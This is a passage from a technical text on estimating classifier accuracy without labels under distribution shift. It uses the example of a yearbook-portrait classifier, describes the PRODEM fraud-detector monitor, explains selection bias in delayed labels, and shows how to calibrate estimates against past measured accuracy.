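Koebler and colleagues studied a much longer period using American yearbook portraits. They trained a small network on portraits from 1930 to 1934 to classify the students as male or female, set up the estimators on those from 1935, and followed the network through 2013. Its accuracy hardly changed until 1966, then dropped sharply and had partly recovered by 1996. AC, DoC and ATC all missed the drop, and only the incremental method tracked it. A likely cause is that young men around 1980 wore their hair much as young women had around 1930. The network had learned to associate such hair with women, so it could misclassify these men with high confidence.

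This case would have been especially misleading for a monitoring team, because the estimates would have agreed with the labels for 30 years before becoming inaccurate.

Solozobov describes PRODEM, which uses a second model to predict from observable signals how much a fraud detector's performance has declined. The second model learns from past declines, much as fitted DoC does. It gives one figure per month, which Solozobov considers too coarse for decisions that a bank must make daily or weekly. PRODEM was tested on Mastercard's private data, so outside researchers cannot check the results.

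Comparisons between estimated and measured accuracy are also harder to interpret in a live system than on old data. Fraud investigators usually look first at the payments the classifier flagged, so the earliest labels are not a random sample. A lender sees repayments only from the applicants it accepted, so accuracy measured on them is not comparable with an estimate for all applicants. The estimate needs to cover the same cases as the labels.

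Any team can still check its estimates by saving each one and comparing it with the measured accuracy once the labels arrive. Suppose the estimates for the last 20 batches were on average 2 points too high, and the errors had a standard deviation of 3 points. A new estimate of 85% then suggests an accuracy of about 83%, give or take 6 points (two standard deviations). Unlike the Poisson binomial interval, this range accounts for past calibration bias. If the labels take six months to arrive, however, it reflects the bias of six months ago.
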